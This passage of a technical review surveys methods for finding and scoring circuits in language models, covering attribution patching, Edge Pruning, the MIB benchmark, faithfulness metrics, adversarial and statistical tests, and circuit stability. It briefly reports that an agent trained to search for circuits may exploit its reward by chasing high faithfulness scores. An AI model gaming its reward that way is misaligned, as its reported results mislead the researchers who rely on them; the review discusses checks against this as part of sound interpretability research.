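The researchers compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by running each circuit with all other connections corrupted. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 connections, partly because EAP gave a low score to the essential connection from the token vectors to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG ranked highly. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 80%. EAP-IG's advantage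 came from the top 50 or so connections. Its full ranking was no better than EAP's, and its estimates weren't consistently more accurate.

Several newer methods change the gradient. Relevance patching, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), replaces it with a signal that keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer, and the method needs only one backward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. PEAP, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also follows connections between token positions. All of these methods still need matched prompts. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), such prompts are much harder to write for natural text and behaviours with several steps than for templates like IOI. The paper proposes a method that doesn't need them.

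### Learning which connections to keep

Attribution methods score each connection as if all the others stayed intact. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead trains a mask over all the connections together. Each connection from component $j$ to component $i$ gets a number $\mu_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and component $i$ receives the input

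$$\sum_{j} \left(\mu_{ji}\, y_j + (1-\mu_{ji})\, \tilde y_j\right)$$

where $y_j$ is what $j$ writes in the current run and $\tilde y_j$ is what it writes on the corrupted prompt. At 1 the connection is intact, and at 0 it is fully corrupted. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the mask to solve

$$\min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{\mu}\right)\right] \quad \text{with at least a share } c \text{ of the connections removed}$$

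A penalty enforces the target by growing when too few connections are gone. After training, the researchers round each number to 0 or 1.

On IOI prompts from 30 templates, with 96.6% of the connections removed, the three methods compared as follows:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | – |
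| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so ACDC and EAP circuits of this size did worse than random guessing. The gap was much smaller on simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template.

Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections, although it took 32 high-end GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". With written instructions, a circuit of 1,041 connections was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. With solved examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 connections was 87.25% accurate, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 connections, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism in both cases. But although the accuracies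 were similar, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on roughly a tenth of the prompts.

A method that optimises a whole mask can also find a combination of connections that happens to give the right output. Conmy and colleagues tested this by scrambling a model's weights so that it contained no real circuit. An earlier mask-learning method still lowered the KL divergence somewhat. They took this as a sign that the method is more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

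### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Papers on these methods used different tasks, metrics and kinds of ablation, which made their results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track uses four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

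For a circuit $C_k$ with a share $k$ of the connections, the benchmark calculates

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything corrupted. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues combine the results for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, into two scores:

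$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the model, so 0 is best. CMD is the better metric for understanding how the model works, including its mistakes.

These are some of the CMD scores. The last two rows are entries from a 2025 competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe:

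| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC Easy, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
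| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Filtered EAP-IG | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

EAP-IG did best on average on both CMD and CPR. Circuits made of whole components did badly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. Exact patching was excellent on GPT-2 but poor on Qwen, even though it measures what EAP estimates. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor result on Qwen. It also tests each connection separately, so it misses interactions between them.

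The competition brought modest gains. The hybrid ensemble, which averages the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask, reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) introduced the filtered version of EAP-IG in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They noticed that a connection's score can be positive on some examples and negative on others, so they resampled the data and dropped connections whose sign was unstable. This gave some of the best CMD scores but failed badly on multiple choice in Llama.

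Small differences in CMD reveal little about how well a method finds the small circuits that researchers want to study. CMD weights every percentage point of circuit size equally, so circuits with less than 10% of the connections make up a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the connections and everything with 5% would score about 0.035, close to the best results in the table, even though it would fail at the 1–2% that Hanna and colleagues aim for.

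High CPR scores can also mislead when a circuit outperforms the model. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) tested JuntaLearner, a search method that takes interactions between components into account, on twelve combinations of model and task. A rival method, MAttr, had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits outperformed the model. JuntaLearner's values of 1 − CMD added up to 9.1 out of a possible 12 over the twelve combinations, while MAttr's added up to only 1.0.

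As of 2026, no method is best on every measure. "Many Circuits, One Mechanism" describes EAP-IG as generally the strongest automated method on the benchmark, while "Understanding AI from the Inside" reports that mask learning usually finds smaller circuits. EAP-IG is a sensible first pass because it takes little compute, and a learned mask or real patching can then refine its result. Any ranking of the methods also depends on the ablation used for scoring. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, cites evidence that changing only the ablation can reverse their order.

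### How good are the answer keys?

The benchmark mostly scores circuits by their behaviour because nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model. The comparisons between ACDC and EAP used hand-found circuits as answer keys, and these keys include guesses. Wang and colleagues described groups of heads in the IOI circuit, and Conmy and colleagues turned this into 1,041 connections by linking every member of one group to every member of the next. For the task with years, Conmy and colleagues left out many early connections that the original account included, because these would have made up more than half of the circuit.

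An automatic search can find a better circuit than researchers found by hand. For the Python documentation task, researchers had picked out eight heads, which, with all the connections between them, gave a circuit of 464 connections with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the full model. ACDC found a smaller circuit that was closer to the full model, with 258 connections and a divergence of 0.33. Scoring it against the hand-picked circuit would count its extra connections as errors. A close match doesn't guarantee a good circuit either. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits could contain most of the right components and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour.

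When a transformer is compiled from a short program, its correct circuit is known. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two models compiled with Tracr, one of which reverses a list. ACDC also did so when it replaced removed activations with zeros, but when it used activations from other inputs, it scored only 0.68 on one model and 0.20 on the other. These models are still an easy test in one respect, because their components hardly interact.

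As a compromise, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the IOI task with a circuit they had specified in advance. On a scale where 1 means the circuit was recovered perfectly, a version of EAP-IG scored 0.81 and ordinary EAP 0.73. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, even though it was among the best methods on IOI in GPT-2. Success on a model with a known circuit is therefore weak evidence about which method to trust on a model whose circuit is unknown.

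## Scoring a circuit

A circuit search always returns some circuit, even if no small part of the model does the task. Before believing the result, researchers need to know whether the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself (sufficiency), whether the model depends on it (necessity), and whether it works for the same reason as the full model. Many papers report a single faithfulness score, which directly measures only sufficiency.

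### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual criteria come from the IOI study. To run a circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over ABC prompts, which contain three unrelated names. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $F(M)$ is the same average for the full model.

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$, the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, is small. The 26-head IOI circuit left a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, so it reproduced 87% of the logit difference. This criterion can reveal that a circuit lacks something essential, but not that it lacks a backup. A simpler circuit with half the heads, and no backup or negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1.

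Completeness is meant to catch what the simpler circuit leaves out. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the circuit and the model should still behave alike after both have lost $K$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them. A circuit containing just one is perfectly faithful. But if we let $K$ be that whole mechanism and remove it from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and fails, while the model still works using the other one. When $K$ is the entire circuit, the criterion also tests necessity, because it compares the performance of the model without the circuit to that of a model with everything ablated.

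The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some. When they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, the differences were small for the full circuit but large enough for the simpler one to show that it was incomplete. They then built subsets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. For the full circuit it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and the simpler circuit did about as badly. The worst subsets mixed heads of several types, and the team couldn't explain them.

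Minimality catches heads that don't belong. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

Removing $K$ first matters because mechanisms can be redundant. If a circuit contains two identical mechanisms, removing a head from one makes no difference until the other is gone. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, but the test was lenient. The smallest effects were around 1% of the original logit difference, and the researchers could choose a favourable $K$ for each head.

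### From a logit difference to a percentage

Researchers often express faithfulness as a percentage, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does. They subtract the fully ablated model's score from both the circuit's score and the full model's score, then divide the first result by the second. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, and 3.6 for the circuit alone. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.6 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.1/3.5, or about 89%.

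Suppose the researcher instead replaces the ablated activations with values from prompts in which the two names are swapped. Replacing every activation gives the same output as running the swapped prompt, so the logit difference becomes −4.0. When only the activations outside the circuit are replaced, they push the output towards the wrong name, and the logit difference reaches only 2.0. The score falls to 6.0/8.0, or 75%, although neither the circuit nor the model has changed.

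If the circuit leaves out a head that normally lowers the right answer's logit, it might reach 4.4 with the original ablation. The score is then 3.9/3.5, or 111%, even though the circuit describes the model less accurately than one that scores 100%.

### How much the method matters

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such differences are common in practice. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed one choice at a time:

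| Choice | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use activations from single ABC prompts instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was significant only for whole heads |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
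| Test only prompts where the right name comes second | Higher than where it comes first |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher than averaging the logit differences first |

The original 87% therefore depends on a particular combination of choices. The result for connections is the most worrying because that test best matches the published hypothesis, which specifies both connections and token positions. The effect of name order fits later evidence that GPT-2 small handles the two orders differently.

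The order of averaging can change a circuit's score substantially. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 4.0/4.5, or 89%. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. Prompts on which the model has little preference between the names can dominate the average of percentages, and Miller and colleagues saw individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

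Even without these outliers, the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit scores far below 100% on many prompts and above it on others.

Some of these choices also change which connections belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues give the example of a small compiled transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions. Setting its activation to zero destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. But positions are the same across inputs, so replacing the activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection can be left out. ACDC scored poorly on compiled models because it searched using activations from other inputs, while the reference circuits included every connection that matters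 when activations are set to zero. When the reference circuits matched the search method, ACDC recovered them perfectly.

Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem with matched prompts. In one of their coding tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. They instead tested their circuits by replacing activations with averages, but still call the results "by no means maximally faithful". A faithfulness score is meaningful only if the ablation is known, and comparing two scores requires that they use the same ablation.

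### Testing circuits statistically

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what a poor circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
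- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much irrelevant connections matter, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscored the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
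|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year in a date range | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the paper's main text describes the documentation circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections matter significantly more than irrelevant ones.

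The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model therefore fails, while one that makes large errors in both directions can pass. Passing the independence test means only that the researchers found no significant relationship, which is limited evidence because they didn't measure how often their test would miss a real one.

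Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and date-range circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so their scores are clearly not due to chance. Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than ablating an equally large random set of connections outside it. But damage is an unreliable measure of necessity, since ablating the IOI circuit can do more damage than ablating every head.

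The IOI and date-range circuits are not minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the date-range circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

Later work has adopted similar checks. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to search for circuits, warns that a high faithfulness score may only show that the agent has learned to exploit its reward. It therefore also checks that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, that a random circuit of the same size fails, and that the circuit contains the components known from earlier research. The last check depends on the quality of that research.

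### Looking for inputs that break the circuit

All these tests average over many prompts, so a circuit can pass them and still fail badly on a few. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the failures. For each of three circuits, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts:

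| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year in a date range | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The average for IOI is close to 0.69, the value that random guessing between the two names would give. The worst IOI prompts look ordinary. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun at a garden, and Rachel gives a kiss to someone. The full model predicts "Brandon", but the circuit alone strongly predicts "Rachel", the name it is supposed to rule out.

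In these tests, the corrupted prompt mentioned the same place and object as the clean one. When the researchers allowed the places and objects to differ, the IOI circuit's average divergence rose to 5.15. They consider this test fair because the published explanation doesn't mention places or objects. But in the worst of these cases, the circuit often predicted "them", and the explanation only covers how the model chooses between two names. The failures with matching places and objects are more damaging because the circuit chooses the wrong name.

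The circuit did especially badly on prompts about kisses and necklaces. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But they tested only eight objects, and some prompts about basketballs were also among the worst.

The date-range circuit did best here, and its top predictions were allowable years even in its worst cases. But it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. A circuit with many unnecessary connections can be very reliable, so researchers have to test reliability and minimality separately.

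### From samples to guarantees

Any score from a sample of prompts is uncertain, and researchers make the problem worse if they keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a statistical method for this situation. To estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within $\varepsilon$, a standard bound requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

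tests, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 tests. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes $n$ in advance. Asiaee instead calculates a range after every test in such a way that, with 95% probability, all the ranges contain the true score. The researcher can then stop at any time.

On the IOI task, circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the logit difference. 357 tests were enough to certify that the largest circuit recovers at least 95%, using a version of the method that accounts for variance in the scores.

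The three-head circuit, which contains only name movers, reached the same standard after 840 tests. This is limited evidence because Asiaee's experiment uses denoising, and the name movers' clean outputs already contain the answer. The experiment shows that these heads carry the right name, but not how they selected it. Asiaee states that the method certifies the estimate but can't show that the chosen metric captures the mechanism. The result also depends on how severe the intervention is. A compressed version of a small image classifier agreed with the original 98% of the time when the test swapped each unit's activation with 10% probability, but only 56% of the time at 50% probability.

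Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and prove that a circuit matches its model across a continuous range of inputs. If $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit and $Z$ contains every small change to a set of images, they require

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Connecting the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input lets a verification program prove that their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. The program can prove in a similar way that the circuit still works for a range of replacement values in the ablated parts.

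In tests on four image datasets, circuits found by ordinary sampling met the first condition in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The verified circuits always met it, because verification guarantees it, and they were only slightly larger, averaging about 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. But finding a verified circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and the networks were tiny by modern standards. Current verification programs can't handle large language models, so this kind of guarantee isn't yet available for circuits like IOI.

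### The right answer for the wrong reason

Even a perfect match doesn't prove that a circuit works the way the model does. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network with six parts and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network combines the parts' outputs with XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1. The first part outputs $x_2$, the next two output $x_1$, the fourth and fifth output $(x_1 \oplus x_2)$, and the last always outputs 0. Identical pairs cancel under XOR, so the network's output is always $x_2$.

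The first part alone reproduces the output, since it is $x_2$. A circuit made of one $x_1$ and one $(x_1 \oplus x_2)$ also reproduces it. Both circuits match the network on every input, and removing anything from either would break it. However, they calculate the answer differently, and neither describes everything the network does.

In the same example, the first three parts together give the right output, and removing any one of them makes it wrong. Removing both copies of $x_1$ at once keeps it right, so a search that tests only single removals can stop with a circuit three times as large as necessary.

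In a language model, ablation can create this kind of difference by itself, as it did when the IOI circuit outperformed the full model on prompts that repeat both names. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that faithfulness scores can also mislead researchers choosing between circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the one with the higher score sometimes reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well. The study attributes this partly to ablation, since replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit runs.

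*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should also test circuits on inputs that the model gets wrong. If a circuit gives the right answer on such an input, it may be doing something useful for the task but missing whatever determined the model's answer. Average accuracy can hide such differences between a circuit and its model, as it did with the CodeLlama circuits that Edge Pruning found.

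If a circuit makes the same mistakes as the full model, that only shows that their outputs agree. To test an explanation of how the circuit produces those outputs, researchers also have to say what each part computes and check it, as a method called causal scrubbing does.

### What a partial circuit is good for

One reply to this criticism is that a circuit can be useful without being complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that they are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Requiring all three would rule out most of the circuits researchers have found.

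A low score also doesn't necessarily count against a study with a narrower aim. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced the ablated activations with those for an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They accept that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not everything that leads to the answer.

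The IOI circuit was useful despite being incomplete, since it led Wang and colleagues to predict that prompts repeating the right name would cause errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found those prompts without it. A partial circuit can support a claim about what certain heads do, if researchers test it directly, but not the claim that nothing else affects the answer. This matters most for safety, because someone who monitored only the IOI circuit's heads could miss whatever changes the answer when the gift is a kiss.

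## Repeating the search to see whether the circuit is stable

A researcher who repeats a circuit search with new prompts, different wording or another kind of ablation might get a different circuit. Sometimes this happens because the search is noisy, and more data would help. In other cases several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, and more data of the same kind won't help researchers choose between them. Researchers call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if only one candidate fits the evidence.

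### Testing every circuit in a tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this with networks that compute the XOR of two inputs. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each of its circuits as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data.

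The researchers then worked out which logic gate each neuron in a circuit could be computing. The answer depends on the cutoff between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. In another of their networks, one neuron's activation was highest when both inputs were 0, lower when one was 1, and lowest when both were 1. With a cutoff of 0.321, the neuron computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. With a cutoff of −0.003, it computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. Later neurons could be interpreted consistently with either choice. In the main example, the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

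Many of these readings are only different labels for the same numbers. But the researchers also started from two known algorithms for XOR and swapped activations between inputs to look for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't leave a single explanation either. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, so spare capacity may be part of the reason there are so many.

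XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can easily fit. Language models receive far more varied inputs, but they also have far more components. Méloux and colleagues could not enumerate the circuits of a large network. In a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same problem in language models, using a copying task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word and ten distractors, then repeats the first five words. The model has to respond with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they are in the training text, and added a control condition that drew from all four. In each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times per condition with new words each time, which produced 75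 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours.

Overlap here is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366. At that overlap, two circuits of 1,000 connections each would share about 536. Circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.385, so most of the variation came from repeating the search and little from how common the words were.

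Despite these differences, the circuits could mostly replace one another. In the four models above 70 million parameters, they averaged 88–96% accuracy on their own band and 86–95% on the others. The one clear exception was in the largest model, where circuits found with common words got only 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words got 92.1% on common ones. The study's explanation is that the rare-word circuits are larger.

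The researchers also looked for a core set of connections shared across conditions. The connections that appeared in all five conditions were not enough, and in the largest model they kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Its circuits were at most about two percentage points more accurate on their own band than on others.

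A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers in which the first token of the prompt selects one of two rules. Under one rule, the model copies a word from the prompt. Under the other, it uses only the last word to look up the answer in a memorised table. Six models learned both rules and used different components for each. Ablating attention heads impaired the copying, while ablating MLP blocks impaired the lookup.

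The same search distinguished the two mechanisms in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and kept 99.9% of their accuracy on new data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and their accuracy on the other rule was 57.7%, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. This is a good control, but the two mechanisms were designed to be very different, so it doesn't show that the method would detect a subtler difference in a model trained on ordinary text.

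Another of the study's tests is weaker than it looks. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with one from a prompt in another band, and models with more than 70 million parameters gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But this figure is for the layer where the swap worked best. That layer was usually close to the output, where the residual stream may already contain the answer.

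### Keeping one connection or all of them

Suppose a search keeps only the connection from head A to head B. An edge-level test of the circuit restores that connection alone. A source-level test restores all of head A's connections to later components, including those the search rejected.

The core of connections that appeared in all five conditions was much more accurate at source level than at edge level. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was about 97% at source level and about 12% at edge level. Even in the smallest model, the gap was 22 percentage points.

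A source-level score can support a claim that a group of heads and MLP blocks is enough for the task, but not a claim about which connections matter. Two circuits that select different connections from the same heads become identical once the test restores all of those heads' connections, so the score can't distinguish them.

### New prompts and new wording

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation that can make a circuit look unreliable. The circuit may change when researchers draw new prompts from the same templates, or when they reword the prompts. A fixed circuit may also score very differently from one prompt to the next.

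Their new method, CEAP, reduces the first kind. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step:

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation after $k$ of the $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric at that point. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 9 in the first step and from 9 to 10 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 0. EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, while CEAP gives 9, which is how much the metric changed. The paper proves that when a function adds up separate branches, CEAP's scores rank the branches by their true effects, which EAP-IG's scores may not do.

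In tests on four models and three tasks, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and ran the search on each. The circuits CEAP found overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, and were about as faithful.

CEAP did not make circuits more stable when prompts were reworded. When the researchers found a separate circuit for each subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also tried the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, hoping that fewer weights would force a model to use one circuit for every wording. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models, but on one of the two tasks the increase was no greater than it was for circuits of unrelated tasks.

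Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can test every possible wording. Low overlap alone doesn't establish this, since the copying circuits also overlapped little and could still substitute for each other. One of their examples is stronger evidence. They used a circuit found on one sentence to push the model towards a plural verb in another, but the model moved towards the singular instead. Testing circuits systematically on other templates would provide much better evidence than this single example.

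The researchers are less worried by the variation between individual prompts. One circuit's error was about 20 times the size of the effect it was supposed to reproduce, even on the prompt used to find it. But such extreme scores again came mostly from prompts on which the full model barely preferred either answer. The score divides the error by that preference, and before this division, the errors on those prompts tended to be smaller than on others.

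### Changing the search settings

Two researchers studying the same task in the same model can also have good reasons to choose different settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested 15,840 combinations of settings on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The combinations covered the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random sample. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis in advance.

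The study examines whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is small or widely distributed. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 41.1% led to "early layers, distributed" and 28.5% to "late layers, sparse". Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Of all the settings, fixing the metric lowered this rate the most, but only to 59.4%.

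Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, while more than a quarter had 10,000. This makes the median overlap of 4% less worrying, since a ten-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one has an overlap of only 0.1%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers identified, the results differed in 27.1% of pairs.

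Across all sizes, statements from random circuits differed 67.7% of the time, less often than those from the discovered circuits. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections involves almost every component, so all circuits of this kind produce the same statement. At equal sizes, random circuits disagreed about the layers in 38.2% of pairs. So the search finds something, but the result still depends heavily on the settings.

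Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, as the copying circuits seemed to be. Two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits don't share one mechanism.

The smallest circuits weaken that argument because they were right on only about half the prompts, which is about what guessing between the two names would achieve. Two circuits that can't do the task will disagree whatever the model's mechanism is. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger, more accurate circuits, and that result is harder to dismiss. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reported agreement of 78–93% for its copying circuits but didn't correct for chance. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of prompts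 by chance. The better evidence in that study is how well the circuits worked on other bands.

Mahale tested only one model and one task, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

### What a guarantee of stability covers

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to remove the unstable parts of a circuit by voting. They run the search 1,000 times, each time after randomly deleting each example from the full dataset with probability $p$. A component enters the certified circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it, and is certified as outside the circuit if more than $\tau$ reject it. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out.

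The guarantee covers up to $r$ changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

If a run deletes all $r$ changed examples, the changes don't affect it. This has probability $p^r$, so the changes can lower a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. The formula gives the largest $r$ for which a share of $\tau$ can't fall below one half.

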